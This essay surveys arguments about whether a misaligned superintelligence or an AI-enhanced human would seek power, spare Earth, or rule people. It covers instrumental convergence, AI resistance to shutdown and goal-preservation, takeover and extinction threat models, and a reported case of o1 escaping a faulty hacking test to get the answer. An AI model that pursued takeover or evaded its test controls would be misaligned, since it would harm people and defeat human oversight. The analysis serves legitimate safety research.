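- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
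- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

In defining instrumental convergence, Bostrom starts with a claim about what would help an agent achieve a single goal (Goal Realization) and infers a claim about what the agent as a whole will do (Goal Pursuit). Thorstad denies that the first claim implies the second, because agents usually have several goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

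The step from Goal Pursuit to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is at least as large. Nearly everyone pursues some money, but few people rob banks, and far fewer try to gain permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because such attempts would probably fail and partly because most people don't find world domination appealing.

Even Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is only about disempowerment, which needn't involve ruling anyone.

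Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about extinction by comparing AIs to states. A state that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy all its competitors, because it may care at least a little about the people in them. The comparison is less reassuring about domination, since many empires ruled weaker peoples they had no wish to exterminate.

### How misaligned would it have to be?

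Thorstad's bank example depends on his scruples, and a misaligned AI might not have any. He replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but no threat to anyone. He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough to pose a threat. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the AI minds some kinds of human disempowerment far less than it should. In *rapid swamping*, it values something else so much that an achievable amount would outweigh the harm to humans.

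Swamping depends on what the AI can achieve as well as on what it values. Suppose an AI gains one point from each data centre it builds and would lose a million points by disempowering humanity. It has no reason to take over if that would let it build an extra thousand data centres, but it does if it could build an extra two million. Its values are the same in both cases, so a system that was safe when weak could become dangerous just by becoming more capable.

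There is some evidence that training can produce goals nobody wanted. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests when keys were plentiful. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a far worse case, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to test millions of drugs.

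Thorstad answers that the real examples mostly involve very simple systems, and that Russell's AI has an implausibly primitive understanding of what people mean. Language models understand instructions much better than that. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours if it were a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons, and it also refused to hoard keys.

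GPT-4o is an old model, which OpenAI released in 2024, and Thorstad says it is far from the best. Its answers show that it could work out what a decent agent would do, but an AI could understand this without caring about it. The same test on a newer model would have the same weakness. Thorstad also notes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would hardly announce its plans. What models do when they have real tools and some reason to misbehave is better evidence than what they say in a chat.

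### What the theorems leave out

Turner and his colleagues tried to replace this kind of argument with a proof that most ways of rearranging an agent's rewards favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad's first objection is that resisting shutdown would explain why people might be unable to stop an AI that was trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. Turner also uses "power" to mean just the ability to achieve a range of goals, so an AI that wanted to save the whales or benefit humanity would seek it too.

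His objection about adding harmless states rests on an example he calls Dreamland, in which a large network of such states replaces shutdown. The AI counts sheep in every state and can move freely between them, but it can never leave the network. Either most AIs really would choose to go there, in which case the threat is easy to fix, or a clever AI would see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same and would value them about equally.

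Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer, which seems plainly right. But it gives up the method of counting states that produced the original result. Defenders of the theorem could count only the differences the AI cares about, but then they would need to know something about its goals, and the theorem was supposed to work without that knowledge.

His last objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearrangements of them. Suppose he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Three in four of the possible arrangements of these numbers would have him commit a crime, the same fraction as in the earlier shutdown example. But nothing in his upbringing made those other values likely, so he isn't law-abiding by luck. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the fraction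 without making him more dangerous.

Whether an AI would seek to dominate humans therefore depends on which goals its training could easily have given it. Thorstad expects that even imperfect training would teach a superintelligence that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. He offers little support for this claim, which is exactly what people worried about misalignment doubt. But he is right that counting possible goals can't settle the question.

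### An agent with random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, is willing to assume what Thorstad disputes. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what she would choose. Her desires give each way the world might turn out a number for how much she likes it. Gallow assumes that she is no more likely to favour one outcome than another, and that how much she likes one is no evidence of how much she likes another.

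Gallow counts what Sia does to bring about an outcome as part of that outcome, and thinks it matters that Turner's model leaves this out. If Sia loves calculating pi, she might not want to stop to take people apart for their atoms, even if the atoms would be useful.

Gallow proves that if Sia has two options, she is equally likely to prefer either. When she has more than two, some biases appear. One is towards options that leave less to chance. An option with many possible results mixes ones she likes with ones she dislikes, so it is seldom her favourite. If her desires follow a bell curve, the spread in how much she might value an option is proportional to

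√(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + ...)

where each p is the probability of one result. This comes to 1 for a certain result, about 0.71 for two equally likely results and about 0.58 for three. If Sia chooses between these three options, she picks the certain one about 37.5 per cent of the time, the next about 32 per cent and the last about 30 per cent. With no bias at all, each would get 33 per cent. Gallow doesn't think that seeking resources or improving one's own mind generally leaves less to chance. An AI can't easily predict what it will choose after it has become more intelligent, so that kind of improvement may leave more to chance.

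Sia is also biased towards keeping her current desires. Suppose she can keep them and choose between A and B, or change them in a way that will make her choose A. Two of the three possible results come from keeping her desires, so if each result is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps them two times in three. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the general claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals, because changing a goal isn't in itself a failure to do what the agent's goals require. But this doesn't seem to address the moment of decision, when the agent still has the old goal and can foresee what will happen to it.

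Sia also favours choices that lead to more choices. If she must take one of ten prizes, offered one a day, she will turn down the first one 90 per cent of the time, because it has only a one in ten chance of being her favourite. This large bias comes from the same arithmetic as Turner's result.

Gallow replies that a bias towards having more choices isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so she will probably play if she picks a plan and sticks to it. The example works, but it is unusual, because staying alive normally gives an agent more choices later on.

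He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People who have to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either. Similarly, Sia might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to devote herself to dancing the Macarena without being at all likely to do it.

Gallow's most doubtful assumption is that how much Sia wants one outcome is unrelated to how much it wants another. An AI that wants paperclips will like a world with a million of them almost as much as a world with a million and one. If goals are structured like this, many of the best plans for very different goals could begin in the same way, by gathering resources. Gallow has asked critics which other way of assigning probabilities to desires they would use. The question is fair, but answering it would again take some knowledge of what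 goals real training produces.

### When power is nearly free

In these arguments, agents hold back from seeking power largely because of what it would take to get it. Gallow says being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Sharadin would happily have many millions but would rather not pursue them.

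Sharadin's main point is that a reason to do something is always a reason to do it instead of something else. Almost any agent would do better with vast resources than with none, but it could usually settle for a moderate amount. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner store needs a dollar, and a million dollars wouldn't make them any more likely to get it. An open-ended goal, such as calculating ever more digits of pi, is different because the agent could always use more resources. Even then, he argues, pursuing vast resources is harder than pursuing moderate ones and can fail in worse ways.

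These drawbacks would mostly disappear for an AI with many copies of itself, because it could go on calculating pi while the copies built power stations. Gallow objects to the general idea that drawbacks shrink as intelligence rises, because a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, and we don't know what a superintelligence wants. That is a good objection for an AI that dislikes the means themselves, but time, effort and the risk of failure get in the way of almost any goal, and copies would reduce all three.

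Fear of humans would also disappear. Shermer quotes the science writer Michael Chorost, who argues that an AI that wants anything will face rewards and punishments, including punishments from us. But our punishments would restrain it only as long as we could carry them out.

Having several goals doesn't guarantee restraint. An agent that wanted only gum would have no use for a free million dollars, but one with nine modest goals and one open-ended goal could use the money. However, each extra goal is also one more that taking power might set back.

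The remaining possible restraint is scruples. Suppose the AI described earlier, which rates success at 100 and peaceful cooperation at 80, is certain to win. If it has no scruples, it attacks. If it counts the wrongness of seizing power as a loss of 30, success is worth only 70 to it, and it keeps the peace however easily it could win. If it counts the wrongness as a loss of only 10, success is worth 90, and it attacks. An AI that rates cooperation at 5 would hold back only if it counted the wrongness as a loss of more than 95.

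Scruples can therefore survive even when power can be taken without risk, and Thorstad's bank example already assumes that he would get away with the robbery. But an AI might be turning down the use of a planet, which is far more than the contents of one bank. If it weighs its scruples against its gains, a large enough gain will outweigh them, which is what Thorstad means by swamping. If a scruple works as an absolute rule, no gain would outweigh it.

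What the scruples are about also matters. An AI that cared about people's health and safety, but not about whether they ran their own lives, might decide that ruling them was the best way to look after them, much as the computer in *Colossus* does. A scruple against hurting people wouldn't necessarily stop it from ruling them, so it would also have to object to controlling them.

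## The case that it would leave humans alone, and the reply about land and energy

Even a powerful, misaligned AI with no scruples might leave us alone because we have nothing it wants. If it can build better power stations than ours and better workers than us, it has no reason to seize our industry or give us orders. It may not even need to be on the same planet.

### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

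The law professor Kiel Brennan-Marquez, in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, looked for evidence in ecology. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work.) He entered the essay in the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, which offered prizes for new arguments about AI risk. He observes that species and human groups with conflicting goals often live side by side without one destroying or subjugating the other, and he describes three ways this happens:

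- *Mutualism*: each side gives the other something. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, probably because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves find rodents more easily near the monkeys and leave the young ones alone. Humans could wipe out bees, but protect them because they pollinate crops.
- *Avoidance*: keeping away costs less than fighting. Jellyfish sting swimmers, and humans could come close to eradicating them, but it is easier to swim somewhere else.
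- *Indifference*: one side takes no notice of the other, as humans take no notice of plankton.

Brennan-Marquez imagines bee intellectuals in 10,000 BC writing papers about the threat from *Homo sapiens*. They would have been right that humans were dangerous, but they would have overestimated the danger. He thinks plankton are the most plausible model for our own future. An AI might spend its time mastering Go, or making art for itself, without our ever noticing.

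He argues that being able to eradicate or subjugate us easily wouldn't necessarily make an AI more likely to do so, because greater ability also makes us easier to avoid. Suppose humans invented a way to kill whole schools of jellyfish with electromagnetic energy. A diver could use the same technology on the one jellyfish in her way, which would be less trouble than eradicating all of them. The AI's choice would depend on which option takes less effort, and we can't tell that just from knowing that the AI is very capable.

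He is right that being able to do something is no reason to do it. But when the stronger side leaves the weaker side where it is, it gives up whatever it could have gained there, and greater ability doesn't reduce that loss. Swimmers give up almost nothing by avoiding jellyfish, but farmers who avoided every forest would give up a lot of farmland, and the better they were at farming, the more they would lose.

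His count of species has a similar problem, because it supports his case only if an AI would need very little of what we need. He points out that humans ignore or avoid far more ocean species than the number of mammal species they have ever met. But plankton have done well when ignored mainly because we don't build cities where they live. He acknowledges that rainforest species have done much worse, and that an AI determined to turn the Earth into a perfect sphere might doom us without meaning us any harm.

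Mutualism can also involve domination. Brennan-Marquez accepts that an AI might "farm" us for whatever we could offer, but he doesn't count this as a catastrophe, and he compares it to the life of Bengal cats, which no longer have to look for food. Farming people against their will is domination even if they are well fed, so his conclusion that subjugation is unlikely depends partly on how he defines subjugation. The AI would also need a reason to farm us, and one with many copies of itself may have no use for our labour.

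### The rest of the Solar System

The argument from space is that a powerful AI might leave humans alone because it could find land and energy elsewhere, whether or not humans were useful or harmless to it. Machines don't need air, liquid water or mild weather, so most of the Solar System suits them better than it suits us. A solar panel in the right orbit is always in sunlight, and the Sun gives off about 2.2 billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth.

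Heat is another reason to leave. Nearly all the energy a computer uses turns into heat, and Earth can shed only so much without warming. If an AI on Earth ran on nuclear power and used a hundred times as much energy as the whole world does now, its waste heat would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. At ten thousand times, the oceans would be close to boiling, and the AI would still be using only about as much energy as Earth receives in sunlight. An AI with very large ambitions would have to pursue most of them elsewhere.

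Effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, often conclude that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is so big. This argument would be convincing if the AI had to choose between the Earth and everything else.

### Taking both

Both species of chimpanzee are in danger of extinction, although many people love chimpanzees and hardly anyone wants to exterminate them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), use this example in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People want the land and wood in the forests where chimpanzees live. Having plenty of land hasn't stopped people from clearing more, because they can keep what they have and take the forest as well. An AI could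 likewise take both the asteroids and the Earth.

Soares made the same argument in his 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?*. He says an AI that cares nothing about us would have reason to burn Earth's living things for energy if they contain more than it would use collecting it, even though the Sun has far more. He recalls from an old calculation that burning the biosphere would yield about as much energy as ten days of the sunlight falling on the same area, which would be a small gain for the AI. The AI might also surround the Sun with solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere or Dyson swarm, and the Earth would then freeze even if the AI never touched it.

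Soares adds that people who had built one superintelligence might build another to compete with it. The first would then again have a reason to act against humans for its own safety, and whether that led to war would depend on how much it stood to lose by fighting.

The need for land and energy would give an AI a reason to displace or kill people, but not to rule them. It could take everything from them without ever giving them orders. Logging companies, similarly, don't govern chimpanzees, because they want the trees and have no use for the animals' obedience.

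### One part in 2.2 billion

The share of the Sun's output that reaches the Earth is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit:

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ (6.37 million m / 299 billion m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Here R is the Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun. The result is about 4.5 parts in 10 billion, so an AI would lose at least that fraction of the Sun's light by leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere for us. It would lose somewhat more in practice, because the gap would have to follow the Earth around its orbit and some of the light passing through would miss the Earth.

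An optimist would say that hardly anyone would refuse to give up so little. Yudkowsky disagrees in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He compares the request to asking Bernard Arnault, a French luxury-goods billionaire with a fortune of $170 billion, for $77, which is the same share of his wealth as Earth's share of the Sun's light. Arnault would still say no, because being able to afford the gift doesn't give him a reason to make it.

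Both sides have the arithmetic right. Let c be the share of its resources that an AI would give up by sparing humans, and w the largest share it would be willing to give up for them. It spares them if

w > c

Optimists point out that leaving humans alone would take only a tiny share of the AI's resources. Yudkowsky replies that no share is small enough if the AI places no value on us. He also argues that if the AI did care about us, the size of the Solar System would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so keeping everyone alive takes about 800 gigawatts, less than one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that falls on the Earth alone.

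Readers on the forum LessWrong, where the essay appeared as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), disputed the comparison with Arnault. One pointed out that he has given large sums to charity, so anyone who predicted that such a rich man would spare something for the poor would have been right. But Arnault chooses which causes to support. Yudkowsky notes that even if Arnault gave away his whole fortune in random gifts of $77, he would fund fewer than three billion things, and $77 has many more possible uses than that.

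Another reader objected that humans wouldn't be asking for a gift, because they already have the sunlight. In this reader's version, you founded a company that made $77 a year, and Arnault took it over and grew it until it made $170 billion a year. You ask him to keep paying you $77 a year so that you don't starve. This describes our position much better, and most people would expect him to agree, but that is because he is human and probably has some sense of what he owes you. The story is evidence about a person's w, and an AI might not have the same sense of obligation.

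### Would it ever have enough?

An AI might also leave us our sunlight because it already had everything it wanted and had no use for more energy. Yudkowsky thinks this is unlikely, partly because companies want systems that keep working at hard problems. If an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and never bothered anyone, its developer would call it a failure and build another one.

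His example is a hacking exercise that OpenAI gave its o1 model in 2024. A fault in the test had kept the computer o1 was supposed to break into from starting. The model searched the network, found a way to control the software running the test, and started a new copy of the target with a command that revealed the answer. Its persistence was impressive, but the exercise had a definite end, so we can learn little from it about whether an AI would have a goal that could always use more energy.

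One such goal would be enough, even if all the AI's other goals were modest. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI can use endless resources on even a modest goal if it wants to be certain of achieving it. An AI that wanted only to paint one car red could keep checking that the car was red and keep building defences against anyone who might paint it blue.

These extra gains soon become very small. An AI that cared about nothing else would still take them, since a tiny gain is better than none. But even a slight wish to leave people alone could outweigh a tiny increase in certainty about the car. So an AI that is almost satisfied is dangerous to us mainly if w is zero or very close to it.

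### The Earth comes first

The figure of 4.5 parts in 10 billion applies to an AI that already has the whole Sun. The AI will start with only the Earth, where its first factories, rockets and power stations will need metal, land and energy. Yudkowsky and Soares say this puts humanity at "ground zero". Even an AI that would be content with a few solar systems might use up the Earth to reach them.

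In her 2025 essay *On Eating the Sun*, Jessica Taylor describes the Sun as containing the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. The Earth has about 1/330,000 of the Sun's mass, so it is a trivial part of what an AI could eventually use, but it is the nearest part.

But the collectors around the Sun needn't be made from Earth. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked out how a civilization could build them by taking Mercury apart. Each batch of collectors would power the mining for the next, so the work would get much faster. It would take 31 years, and most of the material would move in the last four. On that schedule, sunlight on Earth would hardly change for more than a quarter of a century and would then disappear within a few years. People might believe for decades that the AI had gone into space and would leave them alone.

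In a comment on Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that he thought pollution from rapid industrial growth was a more plausible danger to us than a Dyson sphere. The figures for waste heat support him, since an AI could make the Earth uninhabitable while using far less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

It could avoid this by holding back on Earth until most of its industry was in space. Christiano guessed that keeping the planet livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month. During any delay, the expansion of the universe would carry some distant galaxies permanently out of the AI's reach, but Greenblatt estimates that this loss would be well under a billionth of everything the AI could ever get.

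A patient AI with no rivals would therefore lose very little by waiting. An AI that cares mostly about the near future, or one in a race, would lose much more. If several AIs are fighting over the Solar System, a lead of a few days might decide which of them gets most of it, so perhaps none would slow down for our sake. Christiano considered this the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. The same could happen if one AI's copies split into warring factions.

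### Caring very slightly

Christiano's main objection to Soares was about w. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans. Even a very weak preference for keeping people alive, or for getting rid of them, would outweigh a gain that small. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people would gladly spend more than that on preserving the environment, helping aliens, or respecting gods they are pretty sure don't exist.

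He saw no good reason to be confident that an AI would care less than this about the civilization that created it. Training tends to produce messy preferences, which is part of what makes misalignment likely, and those preferences could easily include some slight concern for people. He put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, and thought complete indifference was one of the less likely reasons it would.

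Soares replied that his post was only about a completely indifferent AI. He agreed that an AI might well care a little about "something kinda like humans", but doubted that this would save us. People who want to preserve nature might, if they had the power, remove animal suffering from it or change it to suit their tastes. An AI that preserved humanity in the same way might replace us with an improved version, which he counts as killing us. He thinks getting an AI to care even slightly about actual people, and to keep caring as it becomes far more intelligent, is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment.

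Both sides think that a completely indifferent AI would probably kill us, and neither is certain that an AI would be completely indifferent. They disagree about whether an AI that cared about us a little would care about us as we are. Human kindness to animals supports both views. It shows that a powerful species can care about weaker ones that are no use to it, but also that it seldom leaves them unchanged.

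Caring a little may also not be enough. The price depends on what the AI preserves, as Greenblatt's rough estimates show:

| What the AI keeps | Rough cost as a share of all its resources |
|---|---|
| The Earth, without catastrophic damage | Probably less than one billionth |
| Living people, in shelters on a ruined Earth | Less than that |
| People as software copies of their brains | Perhaps one trillionth |

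An AI with a very weak preference for human survival might therefore boil the oceans and move everyone into a shelter to keep them alive.

Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and about an 80 per cent chance that a small motive would be enough. Together, these give a roughly 70 per cent chance that the AI would have a sufficient motive. After some adjustments, and after adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want to kill people, he expects about half of humanity to die and puts the chance of extinction at 25 per cent. He describes these as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. His results depend most on the 85 per cent figure, which has the least evidence behind it.

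*Foom & Doom 2* makes the opposite prediction, that without some conceptual breakthrough, future AI will be callously indifferent to whether people live or die and not even "slightly nice". It criticises researchers who focus on language models for being too optimistic. If future systems resemble language models, they will at least have learned from human writing, which is full of concern for people. It is much harder to see where a system trained in some other way would get even a trillionth of that concern.

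### Kept alive, and kept under guard

An AI might also keep people because it finds them interesting. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another part of the book's supplement, that an AI could probably build minds that interested it more. If it wanted a historical record, it could store a description of us and use our atoms for something else.

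The kind of slight concern that would lead an AI to leave people alone is respect for their boundaries. One reader of Soares's post thought that AIs trained on human culture might well acquire this respect. Such an AI wouldn't bother to create humans if there were none, but it would respect the boundaries of any it found. This would protect people from being ruled as well as from being killed.

An AI that merely wants to keep people alive could end up dominating them. If it also worries that they might build a rival, it has a reason to control them, whereas a completely indifferent AI has no use for subjects. Soares thought that killing people would be much easier than watching them closely enough to stop them from building one. Carl Shulman, a researcher who largely agreed with Christiano, replied that even several superintelligent police for every human would use far less than a trillionth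 of the AI's resources. An AI that can copy itself could use its copies as the police.

If Shulman is right, dominating humans could let an AI satisfy a faint concern for human life with few resources and no risk. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine several such futures. The AI might, for example, govern people for tens of thousands of years by the values of the 2020s, or steer their development until they became what it wanted. They offer these as illustrations and don't expect any of them to happen.

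Cruelty to humans would also take very little of a powerful AI's resources. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay on LessWrong asked why an AI that put a trillionth of its effort into protecting weaker beings shouldn't put another trillionth into the enjoyment of "exercising arbitrary power over others".

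## The case that some minds would want to rule for its own sake

A megalomaniac who wants human obedience for its own sake would not get it from a billion obedient machines. Machines would be enough for most other goals, because they can work in mines and guard factories. As they get better at human jobs, human labour becomes less useful to him, but he would want human submission as much as ever.

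The orthogonality thesis allows for an AI with this desire but gives no reason to expect one. With a cyborg there is a reason, because it starts out as a person, and some people enjoy having power over others. It would combine an AI's resources with motives that evolved among primates. (A language model may also pick up humanlike motives from the text it learns from.)

### Dominance and prestige

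*The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) distinguishes two ways people can gain high rank. One is dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it, as with a school bully. The other is prestige, which is deference that others freely give, as they might to the best guitarist in the school. Dominance in this sense is a position within a group and needn't involve controlling anyone's whole life, but it is much closer than prestige to ruling people against their will.

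*The evolution of prestige* traces freely given deference to the way people learn. Natural selection favoured learners who could pick out the most successful people around them and copy them. Copying works better at close range, so learners also evolved to flatter and please the people they wanted to learn from. *Dominance, prestige, and leveling* (Cheng, 2019) says that, in return for deference, prestigious people may pass on knowledge, motivate others to cooperate, or contribute to shared projects. A bully needn't offer anything, because people give way to him to avoid getting hurt.

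There is good evidence that people can gain influence through either dominance or prestige. Cheng et al. (2013) put strangers into small groups to solve a problem together. Members whom the others rated as domineering had more influence on the group, and so did members whom the others rated as skilled and respected. Cheng et al. also note that even the most egalitarian foragers have differences in rank, although many of these societies have norms that partly suppress these differences. *Dominance in Humans*, by Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, reviews further evidence that dominance matters in human groups and is separate from prestige.

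A cyborg could keep the human desire for status without wanting to dominate anyone. If it wanted prestige, it would have a reason to be useful to people, and it might cure their diseases to earn their admiration. *The Big Man Mechanism* (Henrich, Chudek and Boyd, 2015) cites anthropological evidence that leadership based on prestige may provide a foundation for cooperation in many societies.

A cyborg might find it harder than an ordinary expert to win prestige. If people defer to experts to learn from them, they have less reason to defer to someone whose skill comes from a computer attached to his brain, because they can't copy it. He could still win them over with gifts. But if he found that they feared him more than they admired him, he might settle for being feared.

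### What a cyborg would keep

The engineer Kevin Warwick has tried a mild version of becoming a cyborg. In 1998 a doctor put a radio chip in his arm that let him open doors and switch on lights. Later, surgeons implanted an array of 100 electrodes in a nerve in his arm. He used it to control a robot hand over the internet between New York and Reading, and felt a signal when the hand's fingers pressed on something. He also exchanged simple signals with his wife's nervous system.

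Warwick (2016), in *Transhumanism*, asks whether people with part-machine brains would see ordinary humans roughly as humans now see cows or chimpanzees. In *Cyborg morals, cyborg values, cyborg ethics* (2003), he had already pointed out that cyborgs could act against humanity's interests. The Irish Times' *Where man and machine will meet* quotes him as saying there is no point in expecting cyborgs to do a deal with humans: "why should augmented humans listen to what humans have to say?"

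If cyborgs came to think of people as cattle, we would have reason to worry, but not reason to think they would want to rule us for its own sake. Farmers control cows for milk and meat, and hardly anyone cares whether a cow admires them. A cyborg that saw people this way would want them only for what they could produce, and copies of the cyborg could probably produce it better. A cyborg would be most likely to want human subjects if it still cared what humans thought of it, and such a cyborg would have changed less than Warwick expects.

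Gizmodo's light-hearted essay *Why Cyborgs and Mutants are More Likely to Kill Us than Robots* describes some motives such a cyborg might have. Enhanced humans would still want territory and nice houses, would resent how ordinary people had treated them, and might be disgusted by reminders of what they used to be. These are mostly reasons to kill or displace people, but the essay also mentions "the satisfaction of making your inferior kin into servants", which is a reason to rule them. A robot servant couldn't provide that satisfaction, because it isn't kin. According to the essay, AIs would probably have less use for us and could go and live on the Moon.

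Enhancement might also change what a person wants. Warwick thinks a part-machine brain would put all of its owner's thoughts on a different foundation. He expects such brains to be connected to a network, and wonders whether their owners would give up their individuality and become "mere nodes". A node in a network might have no interest in personal glory. Blake, in *Technological Transcendence*, asks whether cyborgs would have a different standard of ethics if ethics depends on a creature's nature.

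Warwick's experiments don't test what someone with a part-machine brain would want, because his electrodes were in his arm and changed what he could sense and control. That probably depends on the kind of enhancement. A dictator who gives orders to his robots through an implant is likely to want the same things as one who uses a keyboard, but someone who replaces half his brain might want different things. However, people would choose their own upgrades, and a person who loved ruling would have a reason to avoid any upgrade that he expected to end his desire to rule.

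### The master and the bondsman

Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) gives an account of why someone might want another person's submission for its own sake. In the chapter *Lordship and Bondage*, Hegel claims that a self-conscious being can fully exist as one only if another self-conscious being recognises it, and that nobody can be sure of their independence on their own.

Suppose two such beings meet. Each wants the other to recognise it as independent, without recognising the other in return. They fight, and each risks its life, partly to show that it cares about more than staying alive. If one dies, the survivor gets no recognition. One becomes the master only if the other chooses life over independence and becomes its bondsman. Siep (2014), in *Hegel on the Master-Slave Relation*, explains that Hegel's word for bondage doesn't necessarily mean slavery, but that the bondsman has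 no rights and no contract with his master.

Hobbes also thought people fought over how others valued them. In Hegel's story of the master and the slave, the winner keeps the loser alive because he wants the loser's recognition. Most arguments that an AI would kill humans to use their atoms don't include a reason to keep them alive.

However, the master doesn't get the recognition he wanted from an independent mind, because he has forced the other person to stop acting like one. The bondsman bows because he has to, and the master doesn't respect him enough to value his opinion anyway. Kamal (2004) describes the bondsman's recognition of the master as in jeopardy by the end of the process. The master only consumes what the bondsman makes for him, while the bondsman sees his own skill in it and gains a sense of independence through his work.

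Scholars disagree about how literally to take Hegel's chapter. Siep reports that some recent Hegel scholars deny that it is about social practices or historical events. The chapter is therefore poor evidence about how actual tyrants behave, but it still usefully describes what someone who wants recognition is asking for.

### Copies or people?

On Hegel's account, an obedient copy of the ruler would be a poor source of recognition. It can't refuse, and it is the same mind as the ruler, so its praise amounts to the ruler praising himself. If the ruler let his copies develop their own opinions, their praise would mean more, but then they might not obey him.

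A conquered human has a mind of her own, but she isn't free to say what she thinks. So people are better than copies for this purpose, and free people are better than conquered ones:

| Who admires or obeys the ruler | Has a separate mind? | Free to refuse? | What the ruler gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obedient copy | No | No | Work, and his own opinion repeated back to him |
| A conquered human | Yes | No | Submission, and praise he can't trust |
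| A free human | Yes | Yes | Esteem, if he earns it |
| An AI with its own goals | Yes | Yes | Esteem, if he earns it, and possibly a rival |

A ruler who wanted esteem and thought clearly about it would seek prestige, by leaving people free and trying to impress them. Hegel's difficulty is therefore an argument against domination, but only for a ruler who wants esteem.

Some rulers might want only submission. Hobbes's lovers of conquest don't need the conquered to think well of them. Such a ruler prefers unwilling subjects because he enjoys making them do what they would rather not. Copies built to obey satisfy this motive worse than any other, because they have no resistance for him to overcome. Hegel's argument gives no reason to think that force would fail to satisfy it.

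Even a ruler who wants esteem may not foresee that praise from people he has subjugated won't satisfy him. Hegel's master discovers this only after he has won, and a tyrant may discover it too late to help the people he has conquered, or never. Many rulers have seemed to enjoy praise from people who feared them.

AI could also help a ruler fool himself more thoroughly. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on LessWrong, cites a UK government study in which AI models were more persuasive than expert human persuaders. A ruler who controlled everything people read and used such models to persuade them might produce sincere admirers. Hegel would presumably deny that this was free recognition, since the ruler would have created the admiration himself, but it might feel much the same to him as if it were free.

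The ruler could get esteem without humans by building AIs with separate minds and letting them judge him. That might satisfy an AI that wanted recognition, but it would probably be less satisfying to someone who had spent his early life wanting to impress other people or get even with them.

A mind that wants to rule for its own sake need not want to rule everyone. A few thousand terrified courtiers might be enough, and its desire for subjects would then give it no reason to spare the rest of humanity.

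### Rulers who need their subjects

The closest real counterpart to this cyborg is a person or small group commanding a very large AI workforce. Such people need no implant, and they certainly have the evolved motives.

Until now, rulers have needed the people they wanted to control. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), states have needed their citizens' labour to run the economy and administration, their taxes and their military service. The paper draws on Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that this dependence helped make states more inclusive and responsive. Even autocrats need some popular support, or at least acquiescence. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of how AI systems enable authoritarian rule, discusses an earlier synthesis by Frantz and Kendall-Taylor, who identified three ways autocrats stay in power. They buy off people who could threaten them (co-optation),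 punish opponents (repression) and persuade the public that their rule is rightful (legitimation).

Selectorate theory explains why this dependence affects how rulers treat people. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The *selectorate* is everyone who has some say, at least in principle, in who leads. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a democracy it may be about half the voters, while in a dictatorship it may be a few generals and officials.

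Suppose a ruler has $1 billion a year to spend on staying in power. If he needs a million supporters, he can give them only $1,000 each, and they may prefer good roads and hospitals, which everyone else can use too. If he needs 100 supporters, he can give each of them $10 million and ignore the roads. The theory therefore predicts that rulers who need few supporters will provide fewer public goods.

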